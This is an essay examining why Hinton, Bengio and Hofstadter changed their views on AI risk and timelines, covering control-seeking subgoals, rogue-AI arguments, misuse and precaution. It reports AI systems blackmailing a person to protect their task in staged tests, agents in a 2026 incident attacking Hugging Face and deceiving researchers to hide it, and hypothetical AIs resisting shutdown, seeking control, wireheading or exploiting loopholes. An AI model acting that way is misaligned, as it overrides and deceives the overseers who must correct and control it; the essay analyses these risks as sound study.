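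Hinton was most surprised by how small the networks with these abilities were. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections. He put the number in the technology behind ChatGPT at between 500 billion and a trillion (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*), at most a hundredth of the brain's total. Yet he thought GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person, and at the conference that week he said a thousand times. If a network holds a thousand times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it holds 100,000 times as much per connection. He suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm" than people do.

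These numbers are very rough. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, and nobody has a common scale for measuring what a person and a network know. People also use many of their connections for things a language model never does, such as walking or recognising a face.

Another difficulty with the inference is that brains and large language models learn under opposite constraints. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a person has about 40,000 connections in the brain for every second of experience. A large language model has to fit a huge amount of text into relatively few connections. An algorithm that is excellent at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections may be poor at learning from a handful of examples, and it is not obvious which kind of algorithm is better.

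### Do the models need too much data?

Many researchers thought neural networks were bad at learning from few examples. A child who hears ten million words a year has heard 100 million by age ten, while developers trained the largest language models of 2023 on trillions. LeCun told The New Yorker that any teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, whereas self-driving cars had taken hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training.

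Hinton replied that this compares the wrong things. He argued that a trained language model can pick up something new very quickly from an instruction or a few examples that a user types in, just as a trained physicist can absorb a new experimental result much faster than a school student. In Hamilton's account, this was one of Hinton's reasons for thinking that AI systems might already be outsmarting people.

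This is a fair answer to the claim that neural networks can never learn quickly, but the original objection remains. The model still needed trillions of words to become the physicist in Hinton's comparison. In the systems of 2023, the fast kind of learning was also lost when the conversation ended, because it depended on the model's input and did not change its weights.

Inefficiency is only partly reassuring about the danger, though, because an inefficient learner can still overtake an efficient one if it has enough data and computing power. LeCun's examples do suggest that AI would overtake people at some tasks sooner than others, and Hinton partly agreed. He told an audience in Las Vegas that plumbers were safe for the time being, especially in old houses, where they have to get their fingers into awkward places.

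### Ten thousand copies

Hinton stressed how knowledge spreads more than any other part of the argument. In a November 2023 WNYC radio interview, *Geoffrey Hinton: “It’s Far Too Late” to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, he asked listeners to imagine 10,000 copies of the same neural network, each trained on different data. When one copy learns something, it can share it with all the others by sending them the changes to make to their weights.

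The usual method is simple. All N copies start with the same weights. Each one processes its own share of the data and works out how much it would like to change each weight. The computers then average the proposed changes and apply the result to every copy:

new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Here Δ₁ is the change the first copy would make on its own, and so on. If one of two copies would raise a weight by 0.03 and the other would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. The copies are then identical again and ready for the next batch of data. If 10,000 copies each read for a day, each benefits from 10,000 days of reading, or about 27 years.

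Averaging works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. It would not work for people, whose brains are all wired differently, or for Hinton's mortal computers, which would have to learn by imitating one another's outputs. The lecture abstract calls this "a slow and painful process".

Hinton knew this process well because he had worked on distillation, a way to speed it up. In distillation, a trained network gives its student a range of possible answers with a probability for each, instead of just the right answer as an ordinary teacher would. Hinton compared this to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian, but an unusual one that in some ways resembles a Raphael. The student learns more from that than from the name alone, but distillation is still far slower than copying the weights.

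The same fact gives digital networks another advantage. If a computer breaks, its owner can load the stored weights onto another one and lose nothing. "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," Hinton said at the May conference. In Las Vegas he presented this as bad news for Kurzweil, who hopes to live forever and had spoken there earlier that day.

Hinton sometimes exaggerated how freely the systems of the time shared knowledge. Brown quotes him as saying, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." Copies do have this advantage during training, because developers deliberately keep their weights the same. But developers released ChatGPT after training it, so what one user taught it in conversation did not immediately reach other users' copies.

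### How long would it take to say?

A calculation gives some idea of the size of this advantage. Suppose a network has a trillion weights and a computer stores each one as a 16-bit number, meaning a string of sixteen zeros and ones. The whole network then takes up

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, by a common estimate. At that rate, reciting the network's 1.6 × 10¹³ bits would take about 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 13,000 years. A fast data-centre link, carrying 100 billion bits a second, could transfer them in under three minutes.

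The result overstates how much knowledge the network holds. It counts all 16 bits used to store each weight, but much of that space holds no useful knowledge. Engineers often round weights to 4 bits with little loss of performance, and the knowledge per weight may be lower still. If it were 2 bits, the recital would be an eighth as long.

| Bits counted per weight | Total bits | Time by speech | Time by a 100-gigabit link |
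|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | about 13,000 years | 160 seconds |
| 4 | 4 × 10¹² | about 3,200 years | 40 seconds |
| 2 | 2 × 10¹² | about 1,600 years | 20 seconds |

The calculation also understates what speech can achieve, because a sentence of few bits can draw on everything the listener already knows. Someone who hears that a bridge is closed will change their route, leave home earlier and perhaps warn a friend, though the sentence mentions none of this. Two networks that already share most of their knowledge could also save time by sending only the differences.

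But Hinton was right that people share knowledge much more slowly than digital networks do, even if the totals in the table are much too high. A person who listened to speech without a break for 80 years would take in about 10¹¹ bits, a twentieth of the smallest total. Millions of people can learn from the same book, but each of them still has to read it.

It is less clear that pooling makes the networks more intelligent. Pooling lets a developer train one system on more data than any person could read in a lifetime, which explains very well why the system knows so much. It does not by itself explain why the system would be better at inventing things or making plans. Hinton moved from knowledge to intelligence in a single sentence of the lecture abstract, writing that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at "acquiring knowledge" and that it "may soon be much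 more intelligent than us".

### How goals could lead to control

Hinton thought a very knowledgeable chatbot was more dangerous than a very large library because it can have goals, and he said it was "just wrong" to claim that AI systems have none. He told WNYC that a chess computer has no ego inside it that thinks "I want to win the game", but its makers have wired it up so that it tries to win, which in his view is all that having a goal requires.

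A chess computer can pursue a goal without feelings or a sense of self, but it is harmless because its goal and its possible moves are confined to the board. Hinton thought other systems would have wider goals and more ways to act on them because people would want them to. A system that can break a task into subgoals is more useful than one that needs an instruction for every step. Hinton compared this to a person who wants to get back to the United States and knows, without being told, that they have to get to an airport first. He also compared it to a general telling soldiers to defeat the enemy and leaving them to work out where to point their guns.

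At the conference in May 2023, he treated this ability as mostly still to come. His "big worry", Brown reported, was that somebody would eventually build it into AI systems, though he noted that some versions of the technology already had it.

From there, Hinton's argument is close to the one Russell made to LeCun in 2019. Some subgoals help with nearly every goal, and Hinton thinks the most important is getting more control. A system with more money, computing power or influence over people can do almost any task better. Hinton's argument is a little broader than Russell's, because a system could have reason to take control even if nobody was threatening to switch it off.

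Hinton did not think that cutting an AI system off from machinery and the internet would help, because it could persuade people to act for it. He asked Toronto Life's reporter to imagine a world run by two-year-olds, where an adult could easily take over by promising them free candy.

LeCun found all this unconvincing. "The desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence," he told The New Yorker, attributing that desire to testosterone. This does not answer Hinton's argument, in which the machine needs no such desire. It takes control as a means to another goal, as a traveller goes to the airport to get somewhere else. The New Yorker's reporter made a similar observation about the spiders at Hinton's cottage, which had covered the windows with webs without any wish to dominate.

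LeCun also made a much stronger objection, that it would be "relatively easy" to design AI systems with objectives that match those of people. A system that cared about what people wanted would not take control from them if they objected, however useful control might be. Hinton answered that nobody knew how to build such a system. Neither man could prove his case. Engineers had not yet designed the safeguards LeCun was relying on for machines of that kind, and Hinton's argument rested on that same fact.

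Hinton gave a more detailed version of the argument in an interview with The Atlantic in September 2026. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his example of an AI asked to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way is to get rid of people. A "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world, and that killing them was probably not what they had in mind.

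Hinton's example partly supports the critics, because in it a more intelligent system is better at working out what its instructions mean, which makes one kind of disaster less likely. He still saw two dangers. First, a system may protect itself so that it can finish its task. He mentioned cases in which an AI had tried to blackmail a person who threatened its work, though the best-known cases of this kind took place in staged tests with fictional characters. Second, a system much smarter than people may take control simply "because that's the way to get stuff done". Understanding what people want does not help if that is not the system's main concern, and Hinton said that current AI systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal they have.

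He also pointed to a recent event. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) made a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Hinton's account, the agents had instructions to find out how to exploit a software flaw, worked out how to cooperate, and deceived human researchers to hide what they had done.

This supports his claim, largely a prediction in 2023, that AI systems come up with subgoals nobody gave them. It is weaker evidence that they seek control in general, because the task included exploiting a flaw, so attacking a computer system was close to what the agents were told to do. The agents also hid the attack from researchers, which is more worrying because it made it harder for people to step in.

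In 2023, Hinton changed his mind about how soon people would face the problem of controlling something more intelligent than themselves. He had doubted since at least 2015 that they could control it, so the subgoal argument was probably not what changed his mind. It mainly gave him a clearer way to explain his doubt.

### From 30 years to five

Hinton used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2023, he shortened his estimate to 5 to 20 years. These estimates overstate the change, judging by his earlier interviews. In 2018, the range he gave Ford for when a machine would pass a long Turing test started at ten years.

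The shorter timeline follows fairly directly from his views about digital learning. While he thought AI had to become more like the brain, progress depended on discoveries about the brain, and nobody could predict when those would come. Once he thought existing methods might be enough, much of the remaining work was to build larger networks and train them on more data, which companies were already doing as fast as they could. Time's profile of Hinton estimated that at the current rate of growth, AI systems might have 100 trillion connections, as many as the brain, in less than five years.

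The milestone of 100 trillion connections is a poor guide to when machines will match people. Hinton argued that a network with a hundredth of the brain's connections can already hold far more knowledge than a person. If so, the number of connections is a weak measure of ability. A network might surpass people well before it reached 100 trillion, or it might reach that number and still be unable to do things any child can do.

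Hinton also varied in how he compared current AI with people. In one interview that spring he said that AI systems were not yet more intelligent than people as far as he could tell, and in another that they were "very close to it now". In November he told WNYC that they "might already be as good as us". These statements are hard to compare, because AI was far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, and he rarely said which tasks he meant.

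He was more consistent about how uncertain he was. "Nobody really knows what's going to happen," he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*. He thought people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, an idea he later developed into a proposal. But he pointed out that far more researchers were working on making AI better than on keeping it under control. There was plenty of time to correct that imbalance if superhuman AI was 50 years away, but he now thought it could be five, in which case the researchers who would have to solve the problem were already choosing what to work on.

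## Why did Bengio change his mind?

Bengio reached the same estimate as Hinton, 5 to 20 years, but for different reasons. He thought neural networks still lacked system 2 (deliberate) reasoning. He had spent years trying to give them this ability, and in early 2023 he began to think they might soon have it.

Bengio told TIME in late August 2023 that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". That can only apply to the winter and early spring. By May, Hinton was commenting on a draft of *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, in which Bengio thanked him. Bengio later used Hinton's Cambridge lecture to explain why human-level AI would soon become superhuman. Their timelines are more independent of each other than their arguments about the danger.

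### Looking for failures

Bengio wrote in his August 2023 essay that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures. He found odd cases in which it gave incoherent answers, and took them as a sign that it was still far from system 2. Within a month or two he was more and more impressed. He decided that the best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and were passing the Turing test "at some statistical threshold", meaning roughly that they could pass for human in many conversations but not all. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but most of the time it at least appeared to reason.

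GPT-4 was visibly better at system 2 tasks. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and just used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. He was guessing, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the model.

He then gave up his old estimate that human-level AI was decades or centuries away. He was now 90% confident that it would arrive between 2028 and 2043. The early end of that range worried him most. He told the Senate that scientists, regulators and international organisations would probably need more than five years to deal with the threats.

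### What system 2 meant in his research

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the contrast between system 2 and the fast, associative system 1. Recognising a friend's face uses system 1, while filling in a tax return uses system 2. Many researchers likened language models to system 1 because they answer immediately and can be as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right.

At the turn of the year, Bengio wrote in The Batch's *Hopes for 2023* that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap" between AI and people. He pointed out that a person can learn a new video game quickly, while a neural network needs an enormous amount of play. People are also fairly good at telling causes from effects, and can combine a few relevant facts into an explanation or a plan.

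In March 2023 he and his doctoral student Edward Hu described the missing machinery in more detail. Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, defined reasoning as knowledge plus inference. The knowledge sits in a "world model", which should be compact and made of reusable pieces. Inference is the search for good answers, or for the solutions that have the highest values of

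P(solution | query, knowledge),

the probability of a solution given the question and what the system knows. In the game of Go, the world model is tiny, because the game has only a few rules. But it takes a very large network to find good moves from those rules.

A language model uses a single network both to model the world and to draw inferences from that model. Bengio and Hu thought this was its main weakness, since a network big enough to do inference well can easily learn an overcomplicated model of the world that fits its training data but fails in new situations. They wanted to separate the two parts and train the inference network on questions put to the world model. The number of practice examples would then be limited only by computing power.

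Bengio's laboratory had built generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for this purpose. A GFlowNet assembles an answer x one piece at a time. Its training aims to make the probability of each finished answer proportional to a score R(x):

P(x) = R(x) / (the sum of R over all possible answers).

If three explanations for a wet road score 6, 3 and 1, a GFlowNet should propose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a system that only maximises its score would always propose the first. The spread of the GFlowNet's answers therefore shows how uncertain it is. This mattered to Bengio, who had complained in the new-year essay that AI systems are often highly confident when wrong, which can be deadly in a self-driving car.

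### Why reasoning counted for so much

Since reasoning was the one large piece Bengio thought was still missing, any sign that it was close shortened his whole timeline.

After GPT-4, Bengio thought reasoning might emerge from larger networks with "minor algorithmic changes", as he put it in his June FAQ. If it did not, it might come from other methods that researchers were developing. He had spent over two years on a way of training large networks that he thought could close the gap in reasoning, and he told the Senate that the field might be close to a breakthrough. He wrote in the FAQ that his concern did not depend on scaling being enough.

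Bengio's new view also removed one of his old reasons for waiting, which was that nobody knew what human-level AI would look like. His working hypothesis was now that it would be a big neural network like the current ones, with extra training for reasoning and planning.

In March, however, Bengio does not seem to have found GPT-4 as decisive as he did in August. He and Hu published their post on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 came out, and still thought that more scaling was "unlikely to resolve these reliability issues". They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which larger models do worse, and noted that many of those tasks involve reasoning. Yet in his August essay Bengio remembered GPT-4 as clear progress on reasoning, probably from scale alone. They may have written most of the post before trying GPT-4, or Bengio may have expected the progress to level off.

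Bengio's faith in his own research is weaker evidence than GPT-4's performance, because scientists often expect their current project to succeed soon and outsiders could not test a method he had not finished. The sceptic in the FAQ raises a similar doubt, using almost the same image of hidden hills that Bengio had used in 2018. "Very true," Bengio replied, agreeing that there might or might not be a major obstacle that nobody could see yet. This uncertainty is a good reason not to rule out a short timeline. But it is hard to reconcile with 90% confidence in a range that ends at 20 years, because an unseen obstacle would delay human-level AI.

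### The argument of "How Rogue AIs may Arise"

A short timeline is only alarming if the systems at the end of it are dangerous. In May 2023 Bengio tried to show this with definitions, hypotheses and claims, somewhat in the manner of a proof. A "potentially rogue AI", as he defined it, is an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophic for a large fraction of humanity. An autonomous, goal-directed system sets its own goals, perhaps as steps towards a goal that people gave it, and tries to achieve them. The argument then goes as follows:

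1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would generally surpass people, because of the advantages of digital hardware that Hinton had stressed.
3. Researchers already know how to train AI systems to pursue goals, at some level of performance.
4. So people could build a superintelligent AI that is autonomous and pursues goals.
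5. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
6. Nobody has worked out how to make sure of that.
7. So once the principles of superintelligence are known, someone could build a potentially rogue AI.

Few scientists would reject the first premise. Bengio thought that doing so required believing either that the mind has a supernatural ingredient or that intelligence depends on what the hardware is made of. The fifth step is nearly true by definition, because "potentially" means only that harm is possible. He admitted that the conclusion is just as modest, since it does not show that anyone will build such an AI or that it would do harm if they did. Most of the essay is about why someone might build one.

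The seven steps also leave out how strong the AI would be compared with everyone else. A system cleverer than any one person would still face billions of people, with their armies, police forces and other AI systems. Bengio dealt with this more fully in the FAQ. He worried most about a sudden jump, in which someone finds a better algorithm, runs it on the huge computers that already exist, and gets a system far ahead of all others. He conceded that society would have a chance to adapt if AI improved slowly enough.

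Bengio returned to the problem a year later in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He argued that an AI that matched the best human AI researchers could set off such a jump even if it lacked other human abilities, because its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies day and night to design the next system. He also doubted that a majority of good AIs would always defeat a few bad ones. Someone who releases an engineered disease has a head start while the defenders look for a cure, and an AI has no reason to fear catching it. So whether a rogue AI would be catastrophic depends on how fast AI improves and whether attack is easier than defence, which the formal argument does not establish.

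### Misuse

Bengio began to worry about misuse before he worried much about loss of control. In April 2023, he explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* why he had signed the open letter calling for a pause, which he said he probably would not have done a year earlier. His main concerns were disinformation, the concentration of power, and what people with bad intentions could do with GPT-4's successors. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to say that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He also distanced himself from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, because remote risks are more uncertain and people are suffering now. In the FAQ in June, he answered a sceptic who discounted extinction on similar grounds.

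Bengio's misuse argument is that one person who wants to do great harm could do it by getting hold of a sufficiently powerful AI, even if the AI has no goals of its own. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which take a lot of money and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time. Software is easy to copy, and within months of ChatGPT's release users had found ways around its restrictions. Someone had also made ChaosGPT, which was instructed to destroy humanity. It was a joke and far too weak to do any harm, but Bengio asked what a similar system might do in five or ten years.

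He therefore wanted to limit who could use the most powerful systems. He remarked in the FAQ that cutting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the total risk by almost as much. Suppose N people have access and each has a small, independent chance q of attempting a catastrophe. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is one in a million and a million people have access, the probability is 63%. With a thousand people it is 0.1%, about 630 times lower, so Bengio's claim holds. If q is one in 100,000, the same restriction lowers the probability from near certainty to 1%, only a hundredfold reduction. His claim is therefore true if would-be attackers are rare enough. It also assumes that the thousand people who keep access are no more dangerous than those who lose it.

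### Loss of control

Bengio's other argument was that AI could cause harm even if nobody intended it. After he signed the letter, he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He thought armies and companies would still give AI systems more autonomy to make them more useful, and that the systems might then adopt harmful subgoals. Competition could also make AI systems more autonomous without anyone planning it, if developers kept copying the best-performing systems and those happened to be the more autonomous ones.

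One of his examples was "wireheading", a term from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and keeps pressing until it starves. An AI that learned to control its own reward might behave similarly. Its original task would become secondary, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from taking the reward away.

He also compared misaligned AI to corporations. Society wants corporations to provide useful goods without doing harm, but that is hard to write down as an instruction, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. Some then pollute and pay the fine because it costs less than stopping, or lobby to change the law. The comparison makes the problem of imperfect goals easier to picture, but it is less frightening than Bengio intended because governments have often corrected corporations. He replied that an AI might be smarter than the largest corporation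 and would not need people to carry out its decisions.

The two dangers call for different remedies. Restricting access does less to prevent loss of control, because even careful developers could all be relying on the same faulty method. A perfect alignment method would not prevent misuse, because somebody could still "apply it in an unsafe way", as Bengio told Obsolete. He also feared people who want AI systems to become independent of humanity. He thought it should be a crime, as human cloning is, to try to build an AI that has its own interests and could overpower people.

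### His answers to objections

Bengio wrote the FAQ as a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried, and said he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

When the sceptic proposed unplugging a dangerous AI, Bengio answered that software copies itself easily, that people might not notice how powerful a system had become, and that some might depend on it too much to let anyone turn it off. Unlike Hinton, he thought that isolating the computer might help, but not on its own, because the AI could still influence its operators and companies make money by connecting their systems to as many people as possible. His answers show that neither measure is foolproof, but they don't show that the two would fail if used together.

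The sceptic also suggests that a superhuman AI would understand what people want, so aligning it would be no problem. Bengio replied that an AI could understand what people want and still not do it. To explain how this might happen, his 2024 essay supposes that people give an AI a goal G and a safety rule S, written in ordinary language. There is no problem if the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S. If that is hard, the AI will probably look for a loophole in S, like the supplier in his contract comparison, and a more capable AI would be better at finding one.

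But this assumes that the AI treats S as an obstacle. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask instead. Bengio was sympathetic to the idea, but thought nobody could yet guarantee that it would work.

Bengio agreed with the sceptic that people could build AI as a tool, with no goals of its own. An AI that only answered questions about the world might be superhuman and safe, and this became the idea behind LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025. But he saw that anyone could write a small program that asks such an AI how to achieve some goal and then carries out its answers. Auto-GPT, a program that turned ChatGPT into an agent, had already done roughly that.

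In 2024 he also answered people who say that AI only predicts the next word, or lacks true intelligence or consciousness. He thought these points irrelevant to the danger, which depends on what an AI can do and what goals it has.

Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Bengio thought that, given the stakes, people should have very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about. His critics could reply that anyone who wants to restrict a useful technology should first show that it is dangerous.

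### Precaution and what it costs

To defend his position, Bengio cited a 1939 disagreement between two physicists. Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought it was conservative to play down the possibility. Leo Szilard thought it was more conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio credited the researcher Allan Dafoe with the lesson that caution in science means not claiming too much, while caution in decision-making means preparing for harm that nobody has proved.

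Szilard was right about the physics, but one of his precautions helped to create the weapon he feared. He tried to persuade colleagues to keep their results secret. He also helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb and led towards the American one. Germany never came close to building its own. Szilard took the danger seriously, but that wasn't enough for him to know which precaution was wise. Bengio's interviewer at Obsolete noted a similar pattern in AI, where people worried about the technology's risks had several times decided to build it first.

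A precaution is worth taking, on average, if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the fraction of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss and C is the cost of the precaution. Bengio mostly argued from p and L. Critics have compared this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes any probability, however tiny, a reason to act. He replied in 2024 that the probability was not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a recent survey had put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, and that the losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable.

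The other two terms matter just as much. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 5%, and delaying AI by a year would cut that risk by a tenth, to 4.5%. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay would save 40 million lives on average. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would lose more lives than it saves only if AI could have prevented over two-thirds of a year's deaths. But if the risk is 0.1%, the same proportional cut would save 800,000 lives, and the delay would lose more than that if AI could have prevented just 1.4% of a year's deaths. Bengio was willing to "find the cure for cancer a bit later", which is reasonable if the risk is 5% but much harder to justify if it is 0.1%.

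*One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) quotes LeCun as objecting that slowing research would only reduce the knowledge "we could use to actually make technology better and safer". If he is right, slowing research would not lower the risk of catastrophe and might even raise it, so the precaution would be useless however bad the catastrophe would be. Bengio's answer was to slow the riskiest work and spend far more on safety research, so that knowledge about safety would grow faster than the danger. That could lower the risk, but he did not estimate by how much.

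He did take the drawbacks seriously. The FAQ's sceptic fears that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify constant surveillance, and Bengio agreed that they must not. He argued that authoritarian governments would manage AI badly anyway, because they care most about keeping power and have nobody to check their mistakes. On open-source AI, he accepted that keeping the code and weights of the most powerful systems secret would slow down useful research, including research on defences, but he thought rogue groups would probably have less money and fewer top scientists.

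He was less convincing when he suggested that precaution had little downside. He told Obsolete that it was "not so terrible to regulate" and that regulation would provide "a kind of insurance policy". In the same interview he said offhand that safety makes up something like 97% of the cost of designing a drug, which, if right, would mean that safety multiplies the cost more than thirtyfold. In May he had also proposed banning autonomous AI systems more capable than GPT-4, greatly reducing inequality and ending war. The argument from precaution easily supports audits and more safety research, but a ban needs a separate argument that estimates what it would achieve and what people would give up.

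### "Lost"

Bengio found the change painful, but he denies saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, as the BBC's headline claimed. He wrote in August that he had told the BBC it is "challenging, emotionally speaking, for people who are inside", especially for someone who has built a career and an identity around bringing something good to society. He meant that he was changing his mind about whether his work, as it was then going, fitted his values.

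Pringle, writing in Fortune on the day of the headline, quoted the BBC interview differently. Her version opens with nearly the same words and continues, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Bengio's denial and this quotation could both be accurate if he said that he felt lost, but not that he felt lost over his life's work. But his own version does not include the sentence about feeling lost, and only a recording could settle the matter. Either way, it is safer not to cite the headline as his view.

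In August, Bengio told TIME that his change of mind was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". In the essay that month, he wrote that his grandchild, then 20 months old, was very much on his mind, and that on some days he wished he could brush the subject away. He also wrote that researchers might avoid the subject because they want to think of themselves as good people doing useful work, so they look for reassuring arguments.

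Bengio (2026) was blunter about himself in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers that the news site Transformer published in October 2026. He wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe". He could not face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, and had told himself that catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would find solutions in time. When ChatGPT appeared, he wrote, "the cognitive dissonance became too much", and he could not bear to leave the future of his children and grandchildren to chance.

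In the letter, Bengio describes a faster change of mind than he did in 2023. He writes that he decided "at that moment" to devote his life to reducing the risks, but in the August 2023 essay he first looked for ChatGPT's mistakes, and his concern grew gradually through the winter and spring. He wrote the letter three years later, when he was trying to persuade others to make a similar break. His admission of motivated reasoning is more believable, because it is unflattering and fits the record. He had heard Russell's case in 2017 and argued much of it himself on Facebook in 2019. If motivated reasoning had kept him from acting on it, his calm in those years was poor evidence that the danger was small.

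## Which other senior researchers changed their minds, and which did not?

Few other senior researchers documented a change of mind as Hinton and Bengio did. Hundreds signed the open letters of 2023, but most never said whether they had once thought differently. The best-documented other case is Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University whose 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about minds, mathematics and self-reference, drew many people into AI research.

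### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models OpenAI built before ChatGPT. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, published in The Economist in June 2022, said there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes". He and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time (it answered October 2016) and what fried eggs typically eat for breakfast (toast and fruit). Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he said, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that because he had a poor record of predicting the future.

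Other critics judged GPT-3 in the same way. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) recalled an email exchange in which Hofstadter, Pinker and two others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

Hofstadter's test showed what GPT-3 did by default, but he treated the result as a limit on what such systems could do. A language model continues a text, and in most texts a serious answer follows a serious-sounding question. When somebody told GPT-3 beforehand to reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it gave that reply to the question about the bridge, according to slides on the National Academies website that cite the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong post, noted that ChatGPT apparently got Hofstadter's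 examples right.

A year later he had changed his mind. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview released in June 2023, Kim asked him which ideas from his book mattered most for AI now. He answered with his old theory of meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and he decided that its words meant nothing because they did not track anything in the world. He thought words acquire meaning when a system uses them in a way that matches the world consistently over a long time. Chatbots still failed at this sometimes. He had just seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which is false for n = 1. But most of what they wrote was now coherent, so by his own standard he had to grant that it had meaning. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness.

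Hofstadter said he found the speed of progress "terrifying" and thought about it "practically all the time, every single day". He had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, but now part of him thought they would surpass it in five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He feared that people would become as insignificant beside AI as cockroaches are beside people. In July he told the New York Times columnist David Brooks that ChatGPT was "jumping through hoops I would never have imagined it could". Hofstadter has long held that thinking consists mostly of making analogies, which means seeing the essence of a situation and ignoring the rest. According to Brooks, he thought AI had been unable to do this reliably two years earlier but now did it all the time.

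The interview also shows that Hofstadter's theory of intelligence had failed. He had expected real intelligence to need an architecture about as complex as the brain's, full of what he called strange loops, in which a system represents itself. Signals in a large language model pass through its layers in only one direction, and he would never have thought that "deep thinking" could come out of such a network. (The model does read back each word it has written before choosing the next, so it has a simple loop.) Aaronson (2026) made the same point three years later in *LLMs and self-referentiality*. By then, engineers had built AIs that outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, without needing to build in self-reference.

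### Was he frightened all along?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and Hofstadter's former doctoral student, had already given a very different account of him in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. It opens with a meeting at Google in May 2014, where Hofstadter baffled about 20 engineers by telling them, "I am terrified. Terrified." He said people were rushing ahead "blindly and deliriously".

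Hofstadter's fear had begun with computers' successes at chess and music. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion with fast hardware and a huge search. EMI, a program that composed mazurkas in the style of Chopin, upset him more. He had a pianist play one of them and a little-known mazurka by Chopin to an audience at the Eastman School of Music, and many of the music faculty picked EMI's piece as the real Chopin.

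According to Mitchell, he was terrified in 2014 that intelligence and creativity might turn out to be easy to produce, a "bag of tricks". That would have diminished what he valued most in people, but it is not a catastrophe like a pandemic or a nuclear war. He also had a fear closer to that kind of catastrophe. Although he was "very skeptical" of Kurzweil's forecast of a runaway superintelligence, he worried that it might come true while nobody was paying attention, and that people would become "relics".

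He reversed his opinion of what neural networks could do, and his timeline shrank from centuries to perhaps a few years. But he had feared machines surpassing people since at least 2014, though he doubted then that it would happen soon. He was still undecided about extinction in 2023, saying it was "not clear" that AI would destroy humanity but "certainly conceivable".

Hofstadter has explained his change of mind better than almost anyone. It is harder to show that he had earlier dismissed the risk, because his article in The Economist said machine consciousness was far off and did not discuss catastrophe. There is partial evidence in a recollection that Mitchell recorded years before ChatGPT, in which he said he had not worried much because human-level AI seemed to have no chance of arriving in his lifetime or his children's. He therefore changed his mind about timing, but only partly about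 danger.

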